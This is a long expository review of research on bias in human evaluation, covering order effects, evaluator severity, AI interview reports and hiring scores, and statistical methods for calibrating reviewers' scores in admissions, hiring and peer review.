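The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare people hired with and without it. Turnover was the firms' main problem, as half of all workers left within 99 days. People hired after the test arrived stayed about a quarter longer. The firms did not choose at random where to start, but the result held after adjusting for trends at each location. This suggests that a score can improve hiring even when managers are free to ignore it.

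The researchers then measured how often each manager went against the colour ratings. They counted one exception for each pair of applicants in which the manager hired the lower-rated one and not the higher-rated one, then divided the total by the largest number possible. Suppose six greens, three yellows and one red apply for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and a yellow. Hiring the yellow over the four remaining greens makes four exceptions. The worst possible choice, the red and two yellows, would have made nineteen, so the manager's exception rate is 4/19, or 21 percent. The average in the data was 22 percent.

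Managers who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation above average, stays were 6 to 7 percent shorter. This suggests that managers did not overrule the test only when they knew something it missed, since their hires would then have been at least as good as everyone else's. Locations that made more exceptions also gained less from the test. It lengthened stays by about 26 percent at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9 percent at those one standard deviation above average.

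The study is not an experiment, and Hoffman and colleagues discuss two main weaknesses. They could not see job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would look like one who had overruled the test. The pattern held in cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely. Managers might also have been choosing people who would work faster but leave sooner. However, in data on output per hour, which covered about a quarter of the hires, managers who made more exceptions did not get more productive workers.

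They also compared people hired as exceptions with people the same manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens who had been passed over for a red stayed about 14 percent longer than the red, and yellows about 12 percent longer. Greens who had been passed over for a yellow stayed about 4 percent longer than the yellow, which could be chance. This comparison slightly favours the test, because it includes only the passed-over applicants who still wanted the job later and whom the manager then chose.

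These managers did not supervise the people they hired, and the job needed no teamwork. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's own impressions may be more useful in skilled jobs. The study also does not identify which mistakes the managers were making. Hiring a yellow-rated applicant over a green one because the green looked dull after two impressive greens would raise a manager's exception rate, but so would favoring applicants who share the manager's hobbies.

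### When a model can learn to be less biased than its teachers

Most scores of this kind come from past decisions, which may be biased. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that a model trained on such decisions can learn to remove the bias if they were inconsistent enough, but repeats it or makes it worse if they were too consistent.

To see why, suppose that recruiters underrate graduates of an obscure university. If every recruiter rejects all of them, the records contain no interview results for these graduates, and a model trained on those records cannot show that they would have done well. But if a few got interviews because they had a lenient recruiter or came right after a weak applicant, their performance can be used to train the model. The order effects and differences in severity described earlier are this kind of noise.

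Cowgill also tested a résumé screener in the field. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports that the screener selected better candidates than human reviewers did and raised the interview rates of people with non-traditional backgrounds. Because the model picked candidates itself, this is not evidence about recruiters who see its score.

Cowgill's argument also depends on the model learning from how people performed after the noisy decision. The admissions score that Lee and colleagues studied instead predicts the decision itself, so it averages out individual officers' whims but keeps any bias they share.

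### Reports from AI interviews

In newer experiments, recruiters receive information that did not exist before, from AI interviews that can cover every applicant and not just the few a recruiter has time to interview.

Aka and colleagues ran the cleanest test of showing recruiters such information. They advertised four technical jobs on a recruitment platform and invited all 4,323 applicants to a 30-to-40-minute interview with an AI. They then randomly assigned the 1,108 who completed it to one of two groups of recruiters. Both groups saw the résumé and a computed score for how well it matched the job. One group also saw an interview report with a rating for each skill and an overall score out of 100. A hiring manager who did not know which group had picked whom then interviewed everyone on both shortlists.

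Of the candidates recruiters picked with the report, 46 percent passed that final interview, compared with 29 percent of those picked without it. The difference is 17.5 percentage points with a standard error of 8.5, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 34 points. The range is wide because the shortlists were small, probably around 60 people in each group. Recruiters with the report chose people with weaker résumé scores and stronger interview ratings, so they were clearly using it.

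A second experiment randomly assigned 34,493 applicants for a junior engineering job to a hiring process with or without the AI interview. The estimated gain was 20 points, with a standard error of 11.8. The interview also changed the pool of remaining candidates, since three quarters of the people invited never completed it.

The gain may be smaller elsewhere. Two of the four authors work for the company that runs the platform. The jobs were mostly junior, and the researchers show that the report adds most for candidates with short track records, so they consider their estimates to be at the upper end. Each recruiter stayed in the same group throughout, so unless there were many recruiters, a few good or careful ones in the group with the report could explain part of the gap. The outcome is one manager's judgment in an interview, which may have order effects of its own, though these should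 affect both shortlists equally.

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) worked with a recruitment firm to randomly assign about 70,000 applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines to an AI voice interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated the interviews alongside a standardised test and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 percent more likely to get an offer.

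The additional hires do not seem to have been worse, which is some evidence that recruiters were not simply scoring the AI's interviews more generously. Among all applicants, the AI interviews led to 18 percent more people starting work and 17 percent more still working a month later, according to the abstract of an earlier version, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). So about the same share of new hires stayed. The 2026 version adds that the hires were no less productive.

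The researchers attribute this to noise in human interviews. Interviewers differ in what they ask and how far they follow up, so recruiters get more useful information about some applicants than others. The AI's interviews were more consistent but still adapted to the applicant, and they brought out more job-relevant information. Using the AI removes one source of unfairness between applicants, the luck of getting a good or bad interviewer. But a recruiter still evaluates the interviews one after another, and may be strict or influenced by the previous applicant.

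The AI interviews also had drawbacks. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical problems disrupted about 7 percent of them and that recruiters took about twice as long to review them. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cautions that the result has limited reach because it comes from one provider, one labour market and one type of job.

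### Recruiters' own biases, and a score that closed a gap

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, looked directly for biases in recruiters' scores. They advertised three technology jobs in the United States and interviewed applicants using five standard questions. Professional recruiters scored 1,019 of these interviews without seeing the scores that a widely used commercial AI tool gave the same interviews.

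Recruiters tended to give later answers much the same score as the first one. Their scores changed with the time of day, and they used a narrow part of the scale. The AI's scores varied more from answer to answer and did not change over the day. The similarity between recruiters' scores would not prove anchoring by itself, since an applicant who gives a good first answer probably gives good later ones too. But the AI's scores were also at least twice as good at predicting how applicants were doing in the job market twelve months later, so their greater variation was probably not just noise.

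The researchers measured applicants' success from their LinkedIn profiles, by whether they had a new job, had left unemployment and held a senior position. This standard is independent but imperfect. More than 60 percent of the hundred largest US companies use the same interview platform. If some of the applicants' later employers relied on the same AI tool, its scores would predict the applicants' success partly because they had contributed to it.

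In earlier research, Avery, Andreas Leibbrandt and Joseph Vecci found that evaluators rated women lower than men when they did not see an AI's scores, and that showing them the scores closed the gap. Of the field studies described here, this one comes closest to showing that displaying a score removes a measured bias. Closing the gap does not by itself make the ratings more accurate, because evaluators who follow scores that have no gender gap will have no gap either, however accurate the scores are. The result also concerns bias against a group, which an AI's score could reduce without showing evaluators how the previous applicant affected them.

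### Why evaluators follow some scores and discount others

The studies differ in how much the number told the evaluator that they didn't already know, and this seems to fit the results best.

| Evaluators | What the aid added to the file | How it appeared | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions officers (Lee and colleagues) | Little, since the model used the same application | A score from 1 to 10, meant to guide attention | Little or no change in admissions |
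| Admissions officers (Bastedo and colleagues) | Comparisons with schoolmates, mostly useful for unfamiliar schools | A page of statistics | A shift for unfamiliar schools, and perhaps at the least formula-driven universities |
| Hiring managers (Hoffman and colleagues) | The results of a long questionnaire | Green, yellow or red | Better hires, but frequent exceptions |
| Recruiters (Aka and colleagues) | A full interview | Skill ratings and a score out of 100 | Different and probably better shortlists |

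Officers at Lee's university had read everything the model used, as well as recommendation letters and school reports that it could not use. This extra information was good, so they could reasonably give the score little weight. A score computed from the same file may also share the reader's errors. If both overrate a polished essay, for example, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Aka's recruiters had only a résumé, and about a fifth of the people who completed the interview in the second experiment had listed a required skill in which the AI found no ability.

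But evaluators are not always good judges of their own information. The managers in Hoffman's study presumably thought they had reasons for their exceptions, but on average those reasons were not good enough. The results may differ because an admissions officer reads a long file to make a complicated decision, while a hiring manager has a short meeting with an applicant for a job the test was designed for.

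How an institution presents a score also matters. The officers at Lee's university knew the score was a rough guide to where to spend their time, and no rule attached any consequence to it. Lee and colleagues contrast this with a reform in Kentucky, where a risk score set the recommended bail decision but judges could depart from it. Judges overrode the recommendation in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, which widened a racial gap. In Wilson and colleagues' study, participants saw recommendations for particular candidates and followed them closely.

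High stakes do not reliably make people resist a score. Judges in Virginia lengthened or shortened criminal sentences according to the defendant's risk score, although they made allowances for young defendants and relied on the score less over time. In a randomised trial of a different risk score, judges deciding whether to release people before trial hardly changed their decisions. Both groups were experts making serious decisions. Stakes may matter more for what evaluators are willing to recommend, as when Bastedo's officers favoured disadvantaged applicants more strongly once the financial aid was no longer real.

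Expertise can help evaluators notice when a score is wrong. Lee and colleagues cite a study of child-welfare staff who followed a risk score less often when the system displayed it incorrectly, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. But professional recruiters can also stop paying attention. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that the better an AI is, the less reason people have to try, so a very good aid can lead to worse joint decisions than a mediocre one. In the paper's experiment, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés, and those with the better AI judged the applicants less accurately.

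A score corrects little bias if officers give it little weight. If an officer gives it a weight of 0.1, a contrast effect of half a point shrinks only to 0.45. An office that wants its officers to treat a score as a minor guide, as Lee's university did, should not expect it to do much about differences in officers' strictness or the effects of file order.

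## Re-ordering candidates, adjusting scores and adding assessments

Warnings, feedback and displayed scores work only if evaluators change their judgments. An institution can instead change the process around its evaluators by re-ordering candidates, adding assessments or adjusting scores afterwards. It then has to measure the bias correctly itself, because nobody else will catch an error in its measurement.

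### Correcting decisions afterwards

Echterhoff and colleagues analysed 26,174 decisions by 117 reviewers at the graduate program described in the first section, counting a score of 2 or 3 as a yes. They wanted an assessment that the order of the files could not influence, so they trained a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to predict the committee's final decision from 305 facts about each applicant. Its predictions matched the committee's decisions 98 percent of the time.

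The longer it had been since a reviewer's last yes, the less the classifier's predictions supported the reviewer's decisions. The researchers inferred that a run of rejections biases the reviewer, and turned the pattern into a probability:

chance that the reviewer is anchored = 1 − λ × e^(−λx)

Here x is the number of decisions since the last yes, and λ is a constant fitted to the data. If λ were 0.5, the chance would be 50 percent straight after a yes, 82 percent after two rejections and 96 percent after five. For each decision, a random draw with this probability determines whether to treat the reviewer as anchored. Then the correction applies a rule:

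corrected decision = (anchored AND classifier says yes) OR reviewer said yes

Agreement with the committee rose by about 2 percent, but the bias measure only moved from −0.25 to −0.24.

The rule can only change a no to a yes. Among applicants the committee admitted, it raised agreement with the committee's decision from 90 to 97 percent. Among those the committee rejected, agreement stayed at 84 percent, because the rule could not change the yes that reviewers had given the other 16 percent. The researchers were concerned that reviewers who have rejected many files in a row start accepting weak ones, and the rule cannot reverse those acceptances.

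The rise in agreement is also weak evidence of better decisions. The classifier learned from the committee's decisions, so reviewers who copied some of its answers were almost certain to agree with the committee more often. If agreement were the measure, the best policy would be to drop the reviewers, since the classifier alone matched the committee on 99 percent of rejections and 98 percent of admissions. The committee's decisions were also not independent of the reviewers, because it saw their recommendations. If an applicant scored lower because of their place in the review order and the committee then rejected them, the data would count that rejection as correct. The researchers acknowledge this dependence and say its effect is hard to judge.

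They also applied the correction to an online task in which people said whether products interested them, using customers' star ratings as the standard. The bias measure shrank from −0.22 to −0.14. Agreement on badly rated products rose from 81 to 87 percent. The published rule cannot produce that rise, because changing a no to a yes on a bad product can only lower agreement. Either the experiment used a different rule or the table contains an error.

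### A bias measure that strictness can produce

The bias measure is the correlation between x and the current decision. As described in the first section, a mixture of strict and lenient reviewers could make it negative. Suppose one reviewer admits 10 percent of files and another admits 40 percent, and earlier files influence neither of them. On average, the strict reviewer has rejected 9 files since the last yes, and the lenient one has rejected 1.5. If we pool equal numbers of decisions from both, long runs of rejections tend to be followed by another rejection, because the strict reviewer produces most of the long runs and most of the rejections. The covariance is −0.56 and the standard deviations are 7.8 and 0.43, which gives a correlation of about −0.17.

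That is two thirds of the reported −0.25, without any bias from the sequence. If one reviewer admitted 5 percent and the other 60 percent, the correlation would be roughly −0.3. These correlations are weaker if the count restarts at each sitting, since the average sitting in the data had only 4.5 files. With sittings of five files, the first pair of reviewers would produce a correlation of about −0.1.

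Differences in strictness could also explain why the classifier disagreed most with reviewers after long runs. In the example, the strict reviewer made nearly all the decisions that follow more than fifteen rejections, so any mistakes there are mostly that reviewer's. Calculating the correlation separately for each reviewer would remove this problem, but it would not rule out the possibility that some reviewers read their weak files together.

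The measure is also negative, whereas a contrast effect would make the correlation positive. Differences in strictness could still mask a real contrast effect, but removing that effect would then make the measure more negative. A procedure that strengthened the effect could move the measure closer to zero and so appear to reduce the bias.

### Choosing who comes next

Echterhoff and colleagues also tried to prevent the bias by choosing the order of the files. They considered it unethical to experiment on real applicants, so they tested this only on the product task, with 90 online workers. A neural network learned to predict each person's next decision from their earlier ones. A second program chose the next product to keep the network's internal state low, on the assumption that this state measures anchoring. Nobody checked that assumption, and the state may reflect anything that helps predict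 the next answer, including how fussy the person is.

| Order of products | Agreement on badly rated products | Agreement on well-rated products | Bias measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81% | 58% | −0.22 |
| Alternating strong and weak | 84% | 74% | −0.20 |
| Learned, first method | 89% | 76% | −0.19 |
| Learned, second method | 89% | 71% | −0.15 |

Overall agreement rose by about 7 percent with either learned order and by 3 percent with simple alternation. The changes in the bias measure are less certain. If the 3,570 decisions were spread evenly over the four orders, the difference between −0.22 and −0.15 would be about one and a half standard errors. The standard is also odd for this task, because someone can reasonably have no interest in a well-reviewed book.

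Contrast could even raise agreement. In the model from the theory section, with a contrast strength of 0.25 and an average quality of 6, a candidate of quality 8 who follows a 4 gets 8.5, and a 4 who follows an 8 gets 3.5. Alternating strong and weak candidates therefore pushes both further from the cut-off and makes decisions that were already easy even easier. But a borderline candidate of quality 6, the kind an admissions office most needs to judge fairly, would get 5.5 after an 8 and 6.5 after a 4.

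Radbruch and Schiprowski propose separating candidates with similar backgrounds, because interviewers contrast similar people more strongly. They simulated this with the study-grant data. For each interviewer, the algorithm starts with a random candidate and repeatedly adds the one least similar to the last, judged by the same four background traits as in their analysis of the records. From the new mix of similar and dissimilar neighbours, they calculated that the average order effect would fall by about 40 percent, reducing the 6-point drop after a yes to between 3 and 4 points. With gender as the only known trait, the reduction was about 20 percent.

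This is a calculation from past interviews, and no organisation appears to have tested it. It assumes that the order effect varies with a candidate's background by as much when a scheduler sets the order as when the order is random. The algorithm also orders each interviewer's candidates separately, but a real timetable must not book a candidate into two interviews at once. The researchers did not simulate the consulting firm, where interviewers see only three candidates a day and there is little to rearrange.

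An office can easily give every reader of written files a different random order. This would stop applicants with late surnames from losing out every time, but an individual applicant could still be unlucky in the order drawn. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) makes this objection about sports competitions, citing a finding from figure skating that performing one place later raises a skater's final percentile by 2 percent on average.

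Their alternative is to correct the scores for each candidate's position in the sequence. They assume that an evaluator compares each candidate with everyone seen so far, so the same score means different things early and late. Suppose an evaluator guesses each candidate's final standing on a scale from 0 to 1. A natural guess is r / (t + 1), where t is the candidate's position and r is their rank among those seen so far, counting up from the worst. The first candidate always gets 0.5, because there is nobody to compare them with. Suppose the best of four candidates comes first, followed by the worst, the third best and the second best.

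| Position | True place among the four | Rank so far (from the worst) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best | 1 of 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | worst | 1 of 2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | third | 2 of 3 | 0.50 |
| 4 | second | 3 of 4 | 0.60 |

The fourth candidate has the highest raw score. The algorithm instead uses each score to infer where a candidate ranked among those seen so far. A score of 0.60 for the fourth candidate means third from the bottom out of four, so the algorithm inserts this candidate just below the first candidate. Repeating this for each score recovers the true order. Wang and Pananjady report that their method often produced better rankings than the raw scores did, both in simulations and with scores from online workers.

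The method corrects for evaluators not yet knowing how good the pool is. It does not correct for the previous candidate's extra influence, which was large in the study-grant interviews, because the model uses only the current candidate's rank among everyone seen so far.

### More assessments, and where to spend them

If each interviewer has seen different people beforehand, the order effects in their ratings are unrelated and partly cancel out. Radbruch and Schiprowski simulated adding assessments and found that both organisations would need about ten per candidate, up from three, to halve the influence of the preceding candidates on the final decision.

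The number is so high because the typical size of an average of unrelated errors shrinks only with the square root of their number. Two of the present three assessments follow another candidate and are affected by the order. Halving the average error therefore takes roughly four times as many affected assessments, or eight, plus the unaffected one. For the 14,733 study-grant candidates in the data, going from three assessments to ten would mean over 100,000 more assessments.

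Extra assessments do also reduce every other kind of error that assessors don't share, including differences in severity. At a neuroscience conference in 2023, two reviewers' scores for the same abstract correlated at only 0.161, according to *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025). But each abstract had nine reviews on average, and by the standard formula for averaged scores, the averages from two such sets of reviewers would correlate at about 0.64.

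A better average, however, does not guarantee a more consistent decision. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) used scores from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, to simulate how often a second round of reviewing would lead to the same decisions. Going from two reviewers to five raised the rate of matching decisions by only 3 percent. The rate never exceeded 75 percent, no matter how many reviewers were added, because the senior reviewers who make the final decisions differ in their standards. The paper recommends few reviews for most submissions and extra reviews where the first round was uninformative.

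Radbruch and Schiprowski make a similar suggestion for interviews. Their system would flag an assessment if it followed a particularly strong or weak candidate and could change the final decision. The committee would then discuss the candidate in more depth or arrange another assessment. Under the study grant's rules, a candidate with ratings of 8, 8 and 6 has two yes votes but is one point short of the required 23. If the 6 came right after an outstanding candidate, the system would flag it. It would not flag the ratings of a candidate with 8, 5 and 5, because one extra point could not change the decision.

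The flags should also cover people who benefited from the order, such as a candidate admitted with 8, 8 and 7 whose 7 came after a very weak interview. Much like Echterhoff's rule, reviewing only the unlucky rejections would increase admissions without correcting the mistaken ones.

Most flags would be false alarms. The order of interviews reversed about 2.7 percent of the study grant's votes. Even if flagged votes were three times as likely as others to be wrong, more than nine in ten of them would be right. Radbruch and Schiprowski accept that the threshold has to balance missed errors against wasted effort, but they don't estimate either. The study grant's committees already adjust two or three of about 150 votes per workshop after discussion, so a few flags would fit into the existing meeting. Preferably, whoever reviews a flagged vote should not have seen the candidate who caused the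 flag.

Echterhoff and colleagues also suggest flagging decisions for review instead of changing them. However, they would base the flags on the number of rejections since the last yes, which would mostly pick out files read by strict reviewers. That could still be useful as a check on strictness.

### Subtracting an evaluator's average

Severity looks easier to correct, because a strict evaluator errs in the same direction every time. The simplest method is to subtract each evaluator's average from every score they give. A 6 from someone who averages 5 then counts the same as an 8 from someone who averages 7.

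This removes the evaluator's severity, but it adds an error that depends on the other files the evaluator was assigned. If those applicants are unusually strong, the average is high and the adjustment subtracts too much. When files are assigned at random, the variance of this error is the part of a single score's variance not due to severity, divided by n − 1, where n is the number of files per evaluator. In the Lancaster mini-interviews described earlier, severity accounted for 10.8 percent of the variance and everything else for 89.2 percent. The table applies those shares to evaluators with different workloads.

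| Files per evaluator | Where this workload occurs | Severity removed | Error added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Computer science conference | 10.8 | 22.3 |
| 12 | Study-grant workshop | 10.8 | 8.1 |
| 37 | Texas residency program | 10.8 | 2.5 |
| 50 | Graduate admissions | 10.8 | 1.8 |
| 80 | Swiss research grants | 10.8 | 1.1 |

The adjustment adds as much error as it removes at nine or ten files, and twice as much at five. This may be why John Langford, who chaired the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, wrote of adjusting reviewers' scores that the organisers "generally found it significantly harmful". Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote this remark as evidence that simple corrections often fail.

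An institution can reduce the risk by removing only part of the difference. The best share to remove is n × 10.8 / (n × 10.8 + 89.2), where n is the number of files the reviewer scored. This is 38 percent for five files and 86 percent for fifty. Models that treat each reviewer's severity as a random draw from a bell curve make this partial adjustment automatically. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes such a model at the Swiss National Science Foundation, where ten reviewers might each score 80 of 350 proposals. The foundation uses it to estimate each proposal's expected rank and a range around that estimate.

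Readers for the Texas plastic surgery program rated enough files for the full adjustment to help, provided the program assigned the files more or less at random. After Seaward and colleagues adjusted the scores, the median variance between ratings of the same applicant fell from 0.68 to 0.18. One of the applicants who got an interview only because of the adjustment later matched to the program through the national placement system.

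The fall in variance does not show that the adjusted scores were more accurate, because giving all readers the same average and spread usually brings their scores closer together. A stronger test would be whether the adjusted scores predict another reader's judgment better than the raw scores do. The one applicant who matched shows that the method can change a career, but the program cannot know how the applicants who lost their interviews would have done.

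Even a perfect correction for severity has a limited benefit, because evaluators disagree for many other reasons. The next table uses the Lancaster shares again and treats the remaining two thirds of the variance as noise that differs between interviews. It shows how much of the variance in the final average comes from real differences between applicants.

| Interviews per applicant | Plain average | With severity perfectly removed |
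|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 26% |
| 2 | 37% | 41% |
| 3 | 47% | 51% |
| 4 | 54% | 58% |

Adding a fourth interview improves the result more than perfectly adjusting the scores from three. But the adjustment costs almost nothing once the scores exist, so an institution that cannot afford more interviews still has reason to make it.

### When the pools differ

The table of workloads assumes that every evaluator gets a random selection of files. If one evaluator reads the physics applications and another reads the history applications, subtracting each evaluator's average score also removes any real difference between the two groups of applicants, however many files each evaluator has read.

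Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, show how hard this is to sort out afterwards. They examined 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2026. Each topic had its own group of reviewers, and these groups only partly overlapped. Among papers with an average score near 5, the conference accepted 52.6 percent in the five most favoured topics and 6.6 percent in the five least favoured. The typical gap between two topics was much smaller, about 6 percentage points in 2026. The data cannot show whether the people making the decisions were correcting for strict reviewers in some fields, relying on things the scores left out, or drifting into different standards.

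Evaluators who share some files make it possible to separate severity from the strength of the pool, as in the Rasch model. Ordinary numerical scores need only a simpler version:

score = value of the file + bias of the evaluator + random error

A computer finds the values and biases that minimize the sum of squared errors. The statistician R. A. Fisher developed the method for crop trials and published it in 1940. In *Calibration with confidence* (2017), MacKay, Kenna and colleagues added a weight for how sure each assessor is of each score, so that uncertain scores count for less.

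They tested the methods on data from a university's internal competition for research money, which they altered slightly to protect confidentiality. Eleven assessors had graded 43 proposals, with two assessors for each proposal. One assessor's scores averaged 61.0, compared with 66.9 for all scores. Subtracting averages would treat this assessor as strict and add 5.9 points to the scores they gave. The model estimated that the assessor was lenient by 8.7 points and had received weak proposals, so it lowered those scores.

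The competition had money for ten proposals. Six proposals made the top ten under both plain averaging and Fisher's method, but only four did under all three methods. Yet a statistical comparison gave no clear reason to prefer any of the methods, though plain averaging did slightly better. Even with the two adjusted methods, only the top three proposals were reasonably certain to be in the top ten. Each assessor had graded about eight proposals, too few to estimate the assessor's bias well.

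Results from simulated panels look much better. When MacKay and colleagues simulated 15 assessors and 3,000 files, averaging two scores per file gave a typical error of about 10 points out of 100. Fisher's method cut the error to 6 points with two or three assessors per file, while plain averaging needed more than six assessors to do the same. Adding confidence weights removed about one more point. But the simulation favoured the adjustment, because each assessor read at least 400 files, assessors differed in severity as much as files differed in quality, and the scores followed the model's formula exactly.

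An institution that wants to use such a model has to plan before reading begins how shared files will link all the evaluators, as the Rasch model also requires. Alternatively, it could use other data about the evaluators. *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (Ding, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) suggests using reviewers' records from other conferences, and its simulations show a benefit. A university could pool a reviewer's scores over several years, though the examiners in one of the feedback studies changed so much between years that old records would have poorly predicted their later scoring.

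Adjusted scores can also reveal who the evaluator was. Ding and colleagues give the example of a conference that accepts a paper despite its one lukewarm public review. Anyone who knows which of two possible reviewers is strict can work out that the strict one wrote the review. The conference can hide the reviewer's identity by sometimes choosing the paper it thinks is worse, but this makes its decisions less accurate. The problem is smaller in admissions, where applicants rarely see their scores.

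### Distortions that are not a simple shift

Adding a constant corrects an evaluator who marks everyone one point low. Some evaluators use only the middle of the scale, so they are generous to weak candidates and harsh to strong ones. If scores can be stretched or squeezed as well as shifted, each evaluator has two unknowns. *Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews* (Tan, Bei and colleagues, 2021) works out how many files evaluators must share to correct for both. Its procedure treats each evaluator as a separate group, then merges any two groups that have at least two files in common. If scores contain no random error, the true values can be recovered, up to a common scale, if and only if this merging produces a group that covers every file. Two shared files are enough to link two groups because two points determine a straight line. With real, noisy scores, evaluators would need to share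 many more. The paper's calibration method consistently beat plain averaging, but the tests used artificial data.

Real distortions may not follow a straight line either. Wang and Shah describe a pair of reviewers in which a 0.2 from the first means the same as a 0.1 from the second, but a 0.3 from the first means the same as a 0.9 from the second. On a scale from 0 to 1, no single shift and stretch can describe this pair, because the line through those two points would turn a 0.4 from the first reviewer into a 1.7 from the second. Wang and Shah proved that scores still contain usable information beyond the order in which each reviewer ranked their files, even if the distortions are as unhelpful as possible, provided that each reviewer's scores rise with quality. Using only the rankings, an obvious response to such distortions, would therefore discard information.

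Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better of two files 0.9 and the worse one 0.8, while a strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.2. A coin toss decides which reviewer reads which file. If the lenient reviewer gets the better file, the scores are 0.9 and 0.2, a gap of 0.7. If the strict reviewer gets it, the scores are 0.3 and 0.8, and the worse file leads by 0.5. Because the gap is larger when the better file scores higher, Wang and Shah choose the higher-scoring file with a probability that grows with the gap. One version of their rule chooses it 71 percent of the time in the first case and 67 percent in the second, so it finds the better file about 52 percent of the time overall. That beats a coin toss, but no admissions office could justify a lottery with a two-percentage-point advantage. The result does not show that scores are much better than rankings in practice.

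Rankings have a practical advantage over scores because reviewers often ignore instructions about the scale. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) cites NeurIPS 2016, which asked reviewers to give a 3 or better to the top 30 percent of papers. Nearly 60 percent of reviews gave a 3 or better. A reviewer who ranks ten files cannot put six of them in the top three. The paper estimates that sorting ten short summaries takes about an hour, while scoring one takes about 15 minutes. Reviewers could therefore include a paper in twenty sorts in the time it takes to score it eight times. No one has yet measured how accurately people sort such summaries.

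A ranking doesn't show how good the batch was, so the best of ten weak applicants looks the same as the best of ten strong ones. Institutions can ask reviewers for both scores and rankings. *From Authors to Reviewers* (2025) simulated a method that combines the two. The method rated papers more accurately than averaging the scores when reviewers differed in severity, but plain averaging was best when they had no such bias.
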